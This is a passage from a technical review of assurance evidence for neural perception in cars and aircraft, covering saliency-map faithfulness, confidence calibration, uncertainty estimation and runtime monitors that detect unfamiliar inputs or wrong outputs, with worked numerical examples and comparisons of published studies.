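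When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, the maps were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD over most of the range. The same detector and explanation method therefore need to be checked again for each operating domain. He also warns against reading the differences as safety margins.

His study is also limited, as any such study would be, because a saliency map can only explain a detection that was made. Even with the score threshold at 0.001, the detector produced no sufficiently overlapping box for 1,614 of the 6,000 labelled pedestrians from PIE (27%) and 1,253 of the 6,000 from JAAD (21%), so the audit had to leave them out. Some may have had a badly placed box, but the group also includes pedestrians the detector missed entirely, who are the ones a certifier worries about most.

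Other recent work suggests that the deletion test is fragile. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a breast-scan study from 2026, lists choices that affect the result, including how finely the tester removes pixels and what replaces them. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that some maps scored well while highlighting the wrong regions, apparently because removing pixels in a grid pattern itself disrupts the network. For networks that label every pixel of a scene, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that the most faithful method was neither the fastest nor the most stable. An assessor can learn very little from a single faithfulness figure if the developer doesn't report the settings behind it.

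### Finding faults during development

EASA has studied where such methods belong, together with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. Their joint report by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, uses a camera system that detects other aircraft as its example. It separates explanations of the trained system as a whole from explanations of single outputs:

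| | System level | Output level |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The trained network | One detection, or one failure to detect |
| Methods | Displaying filters; generating or finding images that maximise an internal value | Saliency maps; displaying internal values; simple models that imitate the network near one input |
| Recipients | Regulators, designers, accident investigators | The same people, and pilots |
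| Main need | Checking that the data match the intended operating conditions | Development and certification; help in the cockpit; analysis of failures in service |

Cima and colleagues also count the documented data, the training process and the statistical argument about performance on new images as a system-level explanation, which stretches the meaning of "explanation". This material may give good grounds to believe that a network works, but it need not show whether the network relies on rotors or on sky.

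The methods in the table can reveal that kind of reliance. Daedalean's network once labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a similarly triangular part. In a better-known case that the report retells, a saliency map showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Ordinary testing might have caught both errors, and Cima and colleagues concede this for some of the methods. But tests can miss a flaw the detector learned in training if the test images share the bias of the training images. Suppose 95% of the pedestrians in both sets are on zebra crossings, and the detector misses half of those who are not. In testing, it would miss 2.5% of pedestrians for this reason. In a district where 60% of people cross elsewhere, it would miss 30%. A faithful map that keeps highlighting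 white stripes would expose the problem before anyone collected images from that district. This seems to me the best argument for including explanations in a safety case.

 

Reviewers can misread saliency maps by seeing what they expect to see. Cima and colleagues advise them to start by assuming that the network uses its data wrongly, then gather enough evidence to reject that assumption. They also want requirements set before anyone chooses a saliency method. For example, the maps should change when the weights or labels are randomized, and they should peak on the objects themselves.

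Missed aircraft remain hard to explain. Cima and colleagues note that most explanation methods analyse detections, although missing a real aircraft may be the more critical error. An investigator who knows where the aircraft was can still examine the network's internal values for that location, but nobody on board has that knowledge.

### What operators do with explanations

A heat map is much less useful to a driver or pilot than to an engineer. SMIRK checks the camera image less than four seconds before a possible collision, so a driver who studied a map for two seconds would use up at least half the time. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in this kind of situation.

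Even with more time, people still tend to over-rely on the machine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect output or delegating a decision inappropriately. The user study in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how written explanations affect it. When the AI's advice was right, explanations raised how often participants followed it from 69.9% to 74.6% of cases. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within what chance could produce.

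Other experiments had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone, though this was an exploratory result. Pictures may do slightly better than text, but the small improvement that *Engaging with AI* (2025) found with visual explanations was not statistically significant. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people spent much less time on an explanation when the AI agreed with their first choice. If drivers do the same, they will pay least attention to an explanation when they and the detector have both missed the same pedestrian.

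The system could still give useful help to a pilot with a few spare seconds. Cima and colleagues suggest showing a magnified image of the detected aircraft. The pilot needs to know whether an aircraft is there, and she can check that from the image even though it reveals nothing about the network.

### What a certifier can credit

A safety case needs evidence for a specific claim. Suppose an assessor examines explanation maps for 300 independent detections and finds none that rely on the background. If the maps accurately show what the detector relied on, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of detections under those conditions rely on the background. This supports a claim about one cause of failure, but it doesn't show how many detections are wrong for other reasons or how many pedestrians the detector misses.

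In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a failure signal. They computed saliency maps for three networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path, and measured how concentrated each map was, on the theory that relying on a small area of the image is risky. A score based on these measurements ranked a path that would lead to a collision as riskier than a collision-free one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number and layout of objects in the scene predicted collisions much less well, so the maps contained information about the planner.

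The score would make a poor runtime monitor, though. Yang and colleagues also used it to look for the 10% of cases with the largest path errors. When they flagged a fifth of all cases, they caught 61% to 64% of these large-error cases. If the large-error cases count as failures, the miss rate is 36% to 39% and the false alarm rate is about 15%. Computing one map took 3 to 21 minutes, so for now the method is suited to analysing recorded drives.

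*Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA presentation by Brat, shows that EASA lists explainability separately from the mitigation of risk that remains when a "black box" model can't be explained well enough. A developer therefore can't use convincing heat maps to offset a missing monitor or a weak test result.

Explanations in terms of operating conditions may be easier to connect to a failure rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that relates the reliability of perception to conditions people can understand, and uses the results in an assurance case. If such a monitor identifies low sun combined with a distant pedestrian as a source of errors, testers can collect those scenes and count the failures. If there are too many, the manufacturer can exclude the combination from the operational design domain (ODD).

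## Confidence scores and calibration

Excluding low sun from the ODD keeps a car out of a condition that testers already know is bad. The car can still make errors inside the ODD, and catching them requires a signal that is available while it is driving. The confidence score is the obvious candidate because nearly every perception network produces one. How much a certifier can rely on the score depends on both its calibration and its ranking (whether wrong outputs get lower scores than right ones), which are easy to confuse.

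### How a network produces a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw value for each class, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits a₁, a₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

v_c = exp(a_c) / Σ exp(a_k)

Suppose the logits for one region of an image are 2.0 for "pedestrian", 1.0 for "cyclist" and 0.1 for "background". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, 11.21, gives softmax values of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The confidence score is usually the largest of these. With only two classes, the softmax value for one class is 1/(1 + e^−a), where a is its logit minus the other class's logit.

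Softmax guarantees that the values add up to 1, but it doesn't make them accurate probabilities. According to Aravantinos and Schlicht, they tend to be too high because training rewards extreme scores. The training labels give 100% to the correct class and nothing to the others, even for a blurred shape that the annotator could barely make out. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues write in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that this overconfidence has often got worse as networks have become larger and deeper.

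### Four ways to improve the score

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the pedestrian's score in the example falls from 0.66 to 0.50. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers choose T after training, using labelled images kept out of the training set. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), for example, uses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −ln(q), where q is the score the network gave to the true answer. −ln(q) is 1.2 when q is 0.30 and 4.6 when q is 0.01, so a higher T lowers the average for a network that is often wrong at 0.99.

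A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. Training leads the networks to agree on familiar scenes but not on unfamiliar ones, where their outputs tend to differ. If five networks give a shape in the fog scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the average is 0.68, and the spread is a further sign that the prediction may be unreliable.

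Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout switches off random connections during training, and in this method engineers leave it on during operation. The system runs the same image through the network perhaps ten times, with different connections switched off each time, and averages the results.

Predicted variance suits quantities such as a distance or the position of a runway corner. The network outputs a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

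(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ,

where y is the true value. Suppose the estimate is off by 3 pixels. A σ of 1 costs 4.5, a σ of 10 costs 2.3, and a σ of 3 costs only 1.6. The network therefore does best by predicting a σ about as large as its typical error on inputs of that kind.

These methods differ greatly in cost. The table follows the comparison by Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, with temperature scaling worked out from its formula:

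| Method | Computing per image | Extra storage | Mainly captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One division per logit | One number | Scores that are too high or too low overall |
| Ensemble of N networks | N times one network | N − 1 further networks | Gaps in what the model has learned |
| Monte Carlo dropout, N runs | N times one network | None | Gaps in what the model has learned |
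| Predicted variance | Almost no extra | A few more outputs | Noise in the scene and sensor |

A camera that delivers ten frames a second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each image. If one pass through the network takes 25 milliseconds, an ensemble of five on the same processor takes 125 milliseconds and can't keep up with the camera. Engineers can reduce the time dropout takes by repeating only the last layers.

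### Measuring calibration

A component is calibrated if, for every score p between 0 and 1,

P(output is correct | score = p) = p.

Testers rarely see exactly the same score often enough to check this, so they sort the outputs into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − mean score_b|.

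Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections, grouped into two bins by confidence score. The first bin has 800 detections, with a mean score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90. The second has 200, with a mean score of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean score and accuracy, weighted by each bin's share of the detections. Here it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

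A second detector might have the same accuracies but mean scores of 0.85 and 0.40. Its error is also 0.06, but it is right more often than its scores suggest, which makes it clearly preferable for safety. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis built around a runway example, therefore makes the requirement one-sided. Situations that a model gives a probability p of being safe must turn out safe at least that often.

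Testers check a predicted variance using intervals instead of scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true position should lie within one standard deviation (σ) of the estimate about 68% of the time and within two σ about 95% of the time. If only half the true positions lie within one σ, the predicted σ is too small.

### Boxes, positions and missed objects

Judging whether a detection is correct requires a chosen standard. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, require the right class and an overlap above 0.5, where overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A box can meet this requirement and still be too inaccurate for planning a path that passes a cyclist with a metre to spare.

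One remedy is to include position in the measurement, as *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) does for 3D object detection with a location-aware calibration error. A box whose centre is d metres from the true centre gets a credit of 1 − d/2, or zero if d is more than 2. Suppose a detector outputs ten boxes, all with a score of 0.9, and nine match a real object but are each half a metre off. The ordinary calibration error is zero because 90% of the boxes match. The location-aware error is 0.225, because the average credit is only 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is 0.225 below the score.

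Neither measure covers missed objects, because an object without a box has no confidence score. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime driving images and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset. For the smallest detector, YOLOv8n, the ECE improved slightly at night, from 0.016 to 0.014, while a standard measure of detection accuracy fell by 57.5%. The share of its "person" boxes that were correct rose from 69% to 73%, but the share of people it found fell from 45% to 25%. A certifier who looked only at the ECE would conclude that the detector works well at night. Darkness may not be the only cause of the decline, because the night images came from a different dataset.

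Detectors also produce large numbers of boxes with very low scores, which can make the average calibration error look small. Suppose a detector produces 9,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are right, and 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.90, of which 70% are right. The ECE over all of them is 0.02. If the tester discards everything below 0.5, as a car would, the ECE rises to 0.20. An assessor should insist that both calibration and accuracy be evaluated on the boxes a system would keep, as in earlier work by Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) that Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) describe in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*.

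Networks that label every pixel have a slight advantage because they produce a score even where they miss an object. Sicking and colleagues suggest requiring such networks to assign high uncertainty to those areas. This requirement is sensible, but a network that confidently labels a child as road surface will fail it.

### Why a calibrated score may warn of nothing

A detector that gives every box a score of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot warn of errors, because any threshold either accepts every box or rejects every box. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, make the same point with a weather forecast that gives the yearly average chance of rain every day. They therefore also measure sharpness, which for a runway corner means how small the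 predicted σ is.

A detector can also be poorly calibrated and still separate its errors from its correct outputs. Suppose another detector is right 90% of the time and gives every correct box a score of 0.60 and every wrong box 0.55. Its calibration is very poor, yet a threshold of 0.58 catches every error without a false alarm. A useful warning depends on ranking correct outputs above wrong ones. A common measure of this ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

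For a detector with a single score per box, temperature scaling doesn't change how the boxes rank. A temperature of 2, for example, turns scores of 0.9 and 0.8 into 0.75 and 0.67. A monitor that used to warn about boxes scoring below 0.85 will warn about the same boxes once engineers lower its threshold to 0.70. A developer can therefore report a large improvement in calibration even though the monitor catches no more errors than before. With several classes, temperature scaling can change the order of two images, but it isn't designed to improve the ranking.

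Aravantinos and Schlicht conclude that engineers may be able to skip validating the uncertainty number. They can instead list the faults that matter, such as a pedestrian mistaken for a car, set a threshold, and measure the share of those faults it catches. ISO 26262 calls this share diagnostic coverage, and it equals one minus the miss rate. This seems the right test for a monitor, and engineers can apply it without deciding what a score of 0.83 means.

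Calibration does matter when someone has to weigh one kind of error against another. Taylor and colleagues let an engineer choose a number λ, the number of false detections she would accept to avoid overlooking one object. If a box is real with probability p, keeping it costs 1 − p false detections on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is the better choice when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 9, the system keeps every box with at least a 10% chance of being real. If SMIRK's scores were calibrated, its threshold of 0.448 would correspond to a λ of about 1.2, which would treat missing a pedestrian as only slightly worse than a false alarm. This reasoning fails if p isn't a true probability, so Taylor and colleagues first fit a second model to convert the detector's raw outputs into calibrated probabilities.

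### Averages that hide a condition

A detector that always reports a confidence of 0.9 can be well calibrated on average but overconfident in some conditions. Suppose 90% of the frames are clear and the detector is right in 98% of them, while the other 10% are foggy and it is right in only 18%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90, so the calibration error over the whole test set is zero. Of the 100 errors in a thousand frames, 82 are in fog, where the confidence exceeds the accuracy by 0.72. A car may stay in a fog bank for ten minutes, and the overall accuracy doesn't describe how the detector performs during that time.

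Valentin's thesis distinguishes marginal calibration, which holds on average over all inputs, from conditional calibration, which holds within each group. His example is a model that predicts the same bell curve for every input. On average it is almost perfectly calibrated, but for the rarest inputs the true values mostly lie to one side of the curve.

Calibration cannot be required for every image, since each image occurs only once. Valentin proposes checking it for groups that people can describe, such as times of day or types of runway. Each group must pass two tests, one for calibration and one for whether the predicted spread is too narrow, with a tolerance of 10%. In his simulations, a group needed about 10,000 samples for a perfectly calibrated model to fail by chance less than 1% of the time.

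Five kinds of weather, four distances and three levels of light make 60 combinations, which would take 600,000 samples at 10,000 per combination. For comparison, the night images of Mahin and colleagues contain 829 people. Checking one feature at a time requires fewer samples, but it would miss a problem that arises only with distant pedestrians in the rain.

Valentin bases the final verdict on how likely the number of failed tests is to arise by chance, and suggests a threshold of 0.1%. If 60 tests each have a 1% chance of failing by accident, the probability of four or more failures is slightly above that threshold, so the model would not be rejected. A model that fails only in fog could therefore be accepted. An assessor would do better to require a separate pass for each condition in which a failure could kill someone.

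### When conditions change

The test data considered so far have contained some fog, but under distribution shift they may contain none. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) established how badly calibration can fail under such shift in a large-scale comparison of methods. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises their finding that corrections applied after training, such as temperature scaling, fell short under shift and that ensembles performed better.

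Temperature scaling can fail when conditions change because engineers fit a single number, T, on the images they have, and the car then applies it to everything. If the network is moderately overconfident in sunshine and severely overconfident in snow, one T can't correct both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested the method on satellite images with artificial cloud. A temperature fitted on clear images left the calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before scaling. Ensembles helped, but large errors remained. Satellite images differ from road scenes, but the mechanism is the same.

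In driving, calibration depends heavily on the detector. The three YOLO detectors tested by Mahin and colleagues kept an ECE below 0.03 in all weathers. For Faster R-CNN, an older design, ECE rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, it rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new environments, adds that calibration error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. It is also difficult to correct without labelled examples from the new environment, which a car entering its first snowstorm does not have.

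Taylor and colleagues set a confidence threshold on clear days so that their detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. A separate night threshold brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image. Real objects and false ones had become hard to tell apart by score. Recalibrating a single threshold could correct a uniform drop in scores, but it cannot fix this loss of separation.

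Beemelmanns and colleagues make the correction depend on the input. Their system compares the network's internal description of each object with those of correctly detected objects from training, and adjusts the temperature according to how familiar the object is. In their tests with a camera and a laser scanner, this gave better calibration than the standard corrections, both in ordinary conditions and under shift. The method relies on recognising unfamiliar objects, which is a separate problem with its own error rate.

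*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds predicted uncertainties to a network that locates the corners of a runway. These uncertainties were much better calibrated on landing images than on the other images in the study, apparently because runway approaches vary little and the view is rarely blocked. This is a good argument for a narrow operational design domain (ODD).

Valentin, Katz and colleagues also found that their runway network's uncertainties were well calibrated on their test images, but they warn against relying on them directly. They expect the uncertainties to be right only on data where the network works well. On other data, the network may be confidently and severely wrong. They therefore added a check borrowed from satellite navigation. The system works out the aircraft's position from all the predicted corners together, calculates where the corners should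 then appear, and rejects the result if the predictions don't fit the known shape of the runway. The check still uses the predicted σ to judge what counts as a poor fit, but it also uses the runway's actual dimensions, which don't come from the network.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

A monitor might face deliberate attacks as well as weather. Researchers have known for years that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a network predict the wrong class. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies a variant that changes the confidence but keeps the predicted class the same. Lowering the scores could trigger the fallback repeatedly until the car is unusable, while raising the score of a wrong output could suppress a warning.

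*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that defences against ordinary attacks protect accuracy but do not sufficiently protect confidence scores. It cites an attack by Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) that worsened the Brier score without changing accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an attack lowers the confidence score of a correctly detected pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.6, that detection's contribution to the Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.16, although the detection is still correct.

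An ordinary accuracy test would not detect these attacks. They matter for certification mainly because they show that a network's confidence scores can be unstable even when its answers withstand small changes to the image. A developer who claims that a score is robust therefore needs to test the score itself.

### Testing a score for a particular use

Because no single figure is enough, some researchers have proposed procedures that begin with the purpose of the score. Sicking and colleagues, several of them at Volkswagen, describe a five-step procedure. Engineers first write down what they need the uncertainty estimate for and where it has to work. They then turn this into measurable criteria, choose a method, decide how deeply to test each criterion, and run the tests.

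Each criterion consists of a description of the data, a measure of quality and a threshold. For example, a requirement might allow a car to overtake a cyclist only if it is highly certain of keeping at least one metre away. The data should then be mostly urban scenes with a cyclist close to the car. A suitable measure might be the share of cases in which the true distance lies within the predicted interval, and the threshold would be the lowest acceptable share. A low calibration error averaged over motorway traffic would be irrelevant to this requirement.

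The tests go from the general to the particular. Technical tests check, for example, that the system never outputs a negative σ and how long the slowest calculations take. Global tests then measure average quality inside and outside the network's ODD. Passing them is necessary but not sufficient, so engineers also test subsets and single inputs. They look at the worst few per cent, move a pedestrian gradually further away, or use a search program to find scenes with poor estimates. A final level is open to newer methods.

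Sicking and colleagues also want the estimator to work over a wider range of conditions than the network it monitors. A warning is most valuable just beyond the point where the network stops being reliable, so the estimator must still work there. This requirement makes testing harder, because engineers have to collect data from conditions in which nobody intends to drive.

Criteria in this form would at least give the assessor grounds to reject the confidence indication that an applicant has to provide under EASA's EXP-04. The weak point is the threshold. Sicking and colleagues would derive it from a requirement for the whole vehicle, such as the highest tolerable rate of collisions with pedestrians, by working back through the planner and the tracker to the detector. They call this process "inevitably qualitative", and it depends on assumptions at every stage.

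## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong outputs

A confidence score comes from the same network that produced the output, so when the output is wrong, the score may be misleading too. Many engineers therefore add a monitor that checks for other signs of error, most often an image unlike those the network was trained on. Researchers disagree about how reliably an unfamiliar image indicates a wrong output.

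### Three targets

A runtime monitor can look for any of these:

- **A departure from the ODD.** For example, dusk has fallen and the car is designed only for daylight. Simple rules on the clock, the position or the speed can often detect this.
- **An unfamiliar input.** The image differs from the training data. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD).
- **A wrong output.** The network gets this particular image wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call such an input out-of-model-scope. A network's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, which differs from one network to the next even when engineers train both on the same images.

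For a pedestrian detector inside its ODD, familiarity and correctness can combine in four ways:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A woman crosses in daylight, and the detector boxes her. | A woman in a dark coat stands by a dark hedge, as in many training images, and the detector overlooks her. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A man crosses in a carnival costume, and the detector boxes him anyway. | A man has fallen and lies in the road. The training images showed only people on their feet, and the detector overlooks him. |

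A monitor that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly would warn about the man in costume, where nothing is wrong, but not about the woman by the hedge.

The terminology is not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for an input that fails to activate the internal features on which the network's answer normally depends. This definition follows EASA's guidance on runtime monitoring, which lists the network's internal representation of the situation as something to monitor, alongside its input and output. The network can still answer correctly by luck when those features are inactive, so an assessor needs to ask which meaning an applicant intends.

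### How the detectors work

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) is the broadest survey of these monitors. Most of the monitors it covers use one of four mechanisms.

*Distance in the network's internal features.* Engineers run the training images through the network and record the values in one of its layers. For each class they compute the average μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the values spread and vary together. In operation, the monitor takes the values z for the new image and computes the Mahalanobis distance,

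d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

which measures how far z lies from the average in units of the normal spread. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a new image is off by 1 in each. The distance is √(1² + 10²), or about 10, nearly all of it from the feature that hardly ever varies. A cheaper version records the smallest and largest value of each feature and warns when a new value falls outside this "box". Results depend heavily on which layer engineers pick, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on picking it.

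SMIRK uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the autoencoder and the detector can learn different features from the same images, so the autoencoder may accurately reconstruct a scene the detector can't handle, or poorly reconstruct one it can.

Engineers can train a second network to predict when the perception network is wrong. It learns to distinguish the perception network's past successes from its failures, using either the image or the perception network's internal values. Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, trained a predictor on the sequences that preceded past disengagements, when the automated system gave up control of the car. Such a predictor can in principle warn about an object even when the perception network has drawn no bounding box around it. However, training it requires many recorded failures, which are scarce when the detector is good.

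*Consistency checks* compare the output with data from other sensors or with earlier frames. Zhou and colleagues compared a network's labelled image with points from a laser scanner, and Ramanagopal and colleagues used a second camera to find objects the detector had missed. A check over time can flag a pedestrian who appears and disappears across successive frames. Ferreira and colleagues rate the cross-sensor checks as very powerful, but only for geometry. A laser scanner can confirm that something stands at the kerb, but not that a traffic sign reads 50 rather than 80.

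### Whether unfamiliarity is the right target

Guérin and colleagues argue that it isn't, starting with the definition of "out-of-distribution". They brightened a classifier's test images in steps, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. The data don't determine at which step the images became out-of-distribution, so whoever builds the test has to choose.

Their other argument would hold even if everyone agreed on a boundary. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in an experiment because the tester knows where each image came from, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. They tested two networks on 27 collections of unfamiliar images, which had new kinds of object, altered brightness or sharpness, or deliberate attacks. Even with new kinds of object, which the classifier can never label correctly, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of errors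 in most cases because the classifier also failed on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the target is unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the one that caught the most errors did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who picks a monitor by its OOD results may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

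One objection is that a car can't determine whether an output is wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which shares some authors with the critique, acknowledges that the model scope is "purely theoretical", since finding it would require the true answer for every possible input. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only the training images.

This reply holds on the road but not in the laboratory, where testers have labelled data and can count the errors a monitor catches. Guérin and colleagues object to scoring monitors there on whether they recognise unfamiliar images, not to monitors that measure distance from the training data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, scores monitors by the errors they catch. Scoring them this way also suggests a small improvement. A network usually gets some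 of its own training images wrong, and a monitor that learns "normal" from those images learns to accept errors. Leaving those images out of the monitor's training raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Testers have labels only for images somebody collected, and *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that no dataset can represent everything outside a component's intended use. Testers can measure how often an advanced detector raises false alarms and can rank it against others, but they can't state what share of all out-of-scope inputs it will catch. That share is easier to estimate for a simple rule. If half of the out-of-scope cases arise because a car built for Germany has left the country, and a position check catches 99% of those, the check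 catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. The 50% is also an estimate, but an assessor can question it.

### What theory says about unfamiliar inputs

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses learning theory to examine whether a detector trained only on familiar inputs can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. The paper defines the task as learnable if there is a single algorithm whose expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of training examples grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

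Ordinary classification has guarantees that hold for any data distribution. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that out-of-distribution detection has no such guarantees. No algorithm succeeds in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Even if they never overlap, success depends on further conditions.

Two imaginary cities illustrate the reason. Electric scooters are part of normal traffic in the first city but new in the second. By chance, the first city's training images contain no scooters and are identical to the second's. Any algorithm therefore produces the same detector for both cities, and its treatment of scooters is wrong in one of them. More images help in the first city, but for any finite set of images there are other pairs of cities where the set could have come from either city.

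Fang and colleagues prove that, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn to tell them apart exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is so large that the result gives a developer little reassurance. Fang and colleagues are more optimistic about images that differ clearly from the training set in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

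Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, add a distinction that matters for certification. A task is uniformly learnable if someone can state in advance how many examples will be enough for a given accuracy. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm eventually gets there but nobody can set a limit beforehand. Their results include these:

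| What one may assume | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | Not in general, even non-uniformly |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | Yes, non-uniformly |
| A gap of more than τ, and familiar inputs fill a region of limited size | Yes, uniformly |

If a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a detector can accept only inputs that lie within τ of some training example. No unfamiliar input can be that close, so the detector never misses one, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. But this guarantee depends on the assumed gap, and a fallen pedestrian and a bundle of clothes in the road may be very close together, both in pixels and in a network's features. The theorems also cover only unfamiliar inputs, so they provide no guarantee in the case of the woman by the hedge.

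### Simple scores against specialised detectors

Developers can't determine the best detector from theory, so they rely on benchmarks. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential one in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They noticed that several research communities claimed to detect failures but tested their methods separately, so the team compared the methods on the same tests, with the plain softmax confidence score as the baseline.

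Their measure is the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all possible thresholds. Suppose a classifier gives four answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest score, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.06. If it has the highest score, they are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which average 0.52. The measure also rewards a more accurate classifier, since making fewer errors lowers these rates too.

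No specialised method beat the softmax baselines across the range of tests. With a transformer network, the results for the plain score and for Mahalanobis distance were as follows (multiplied by 1,000, lower is better):

| Test images | Plain score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| The same, artificially corrupted | 9.77 | 16.0 |
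| Familiar categories, unfamiliar subtypes | 105 | 159 |
| House numbers, with unrelated photographs mixed in | 52.7 | 48.8 |

Distance-based detection performed best when the unfamiliar images were unrelated to the task. Such images are the easiest to recognise as unfamiliar and probably the least relevant to a car. ConfidNet, a learned failure predictor, had mixed results. With a smaller network, its value was about half the baseline's on ordinary tissue scans (5.0 against 10.1) but more than double the baseline's on wildlife photographs (143 against 62).

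Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding made the plain softmax score perform worse. At the usual 32-bit precision, many very high scores round to exactly 1, so the monitor can no longer rank them. For the transformer on small photographs, the chance that a correct output outranked a wrong one was 0.86 at 32 bits and 0.95 at 64. An assessor who sees a new detector beat "the softmax baseline" should ask what precision was used to compute the baseline.

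None of these tests involved road scenes, and the classifiers are now old, but researchers still haven't agreed on which technique is best. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results and differing test methods in the literature, and concluded that nobody could yet say which techniques work. They add that monitors based on softmax scores do well on unfamiliar and corrupted images but seem to do worse at detecting actual errors.

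### Three monitors on one runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests all three targets on one aviation task, finding the runway in a camera image during landing. The team, from Thales and several research institutes, assigned each monitor to a target by what it examines. An ODD monitor checks declared conditions, usually with other sensors. An unfamiliarity monitor examines only the input. Any monitor that reads the network's internal values or output counts as an error monitor, including most of what the literature calls OOD detection.

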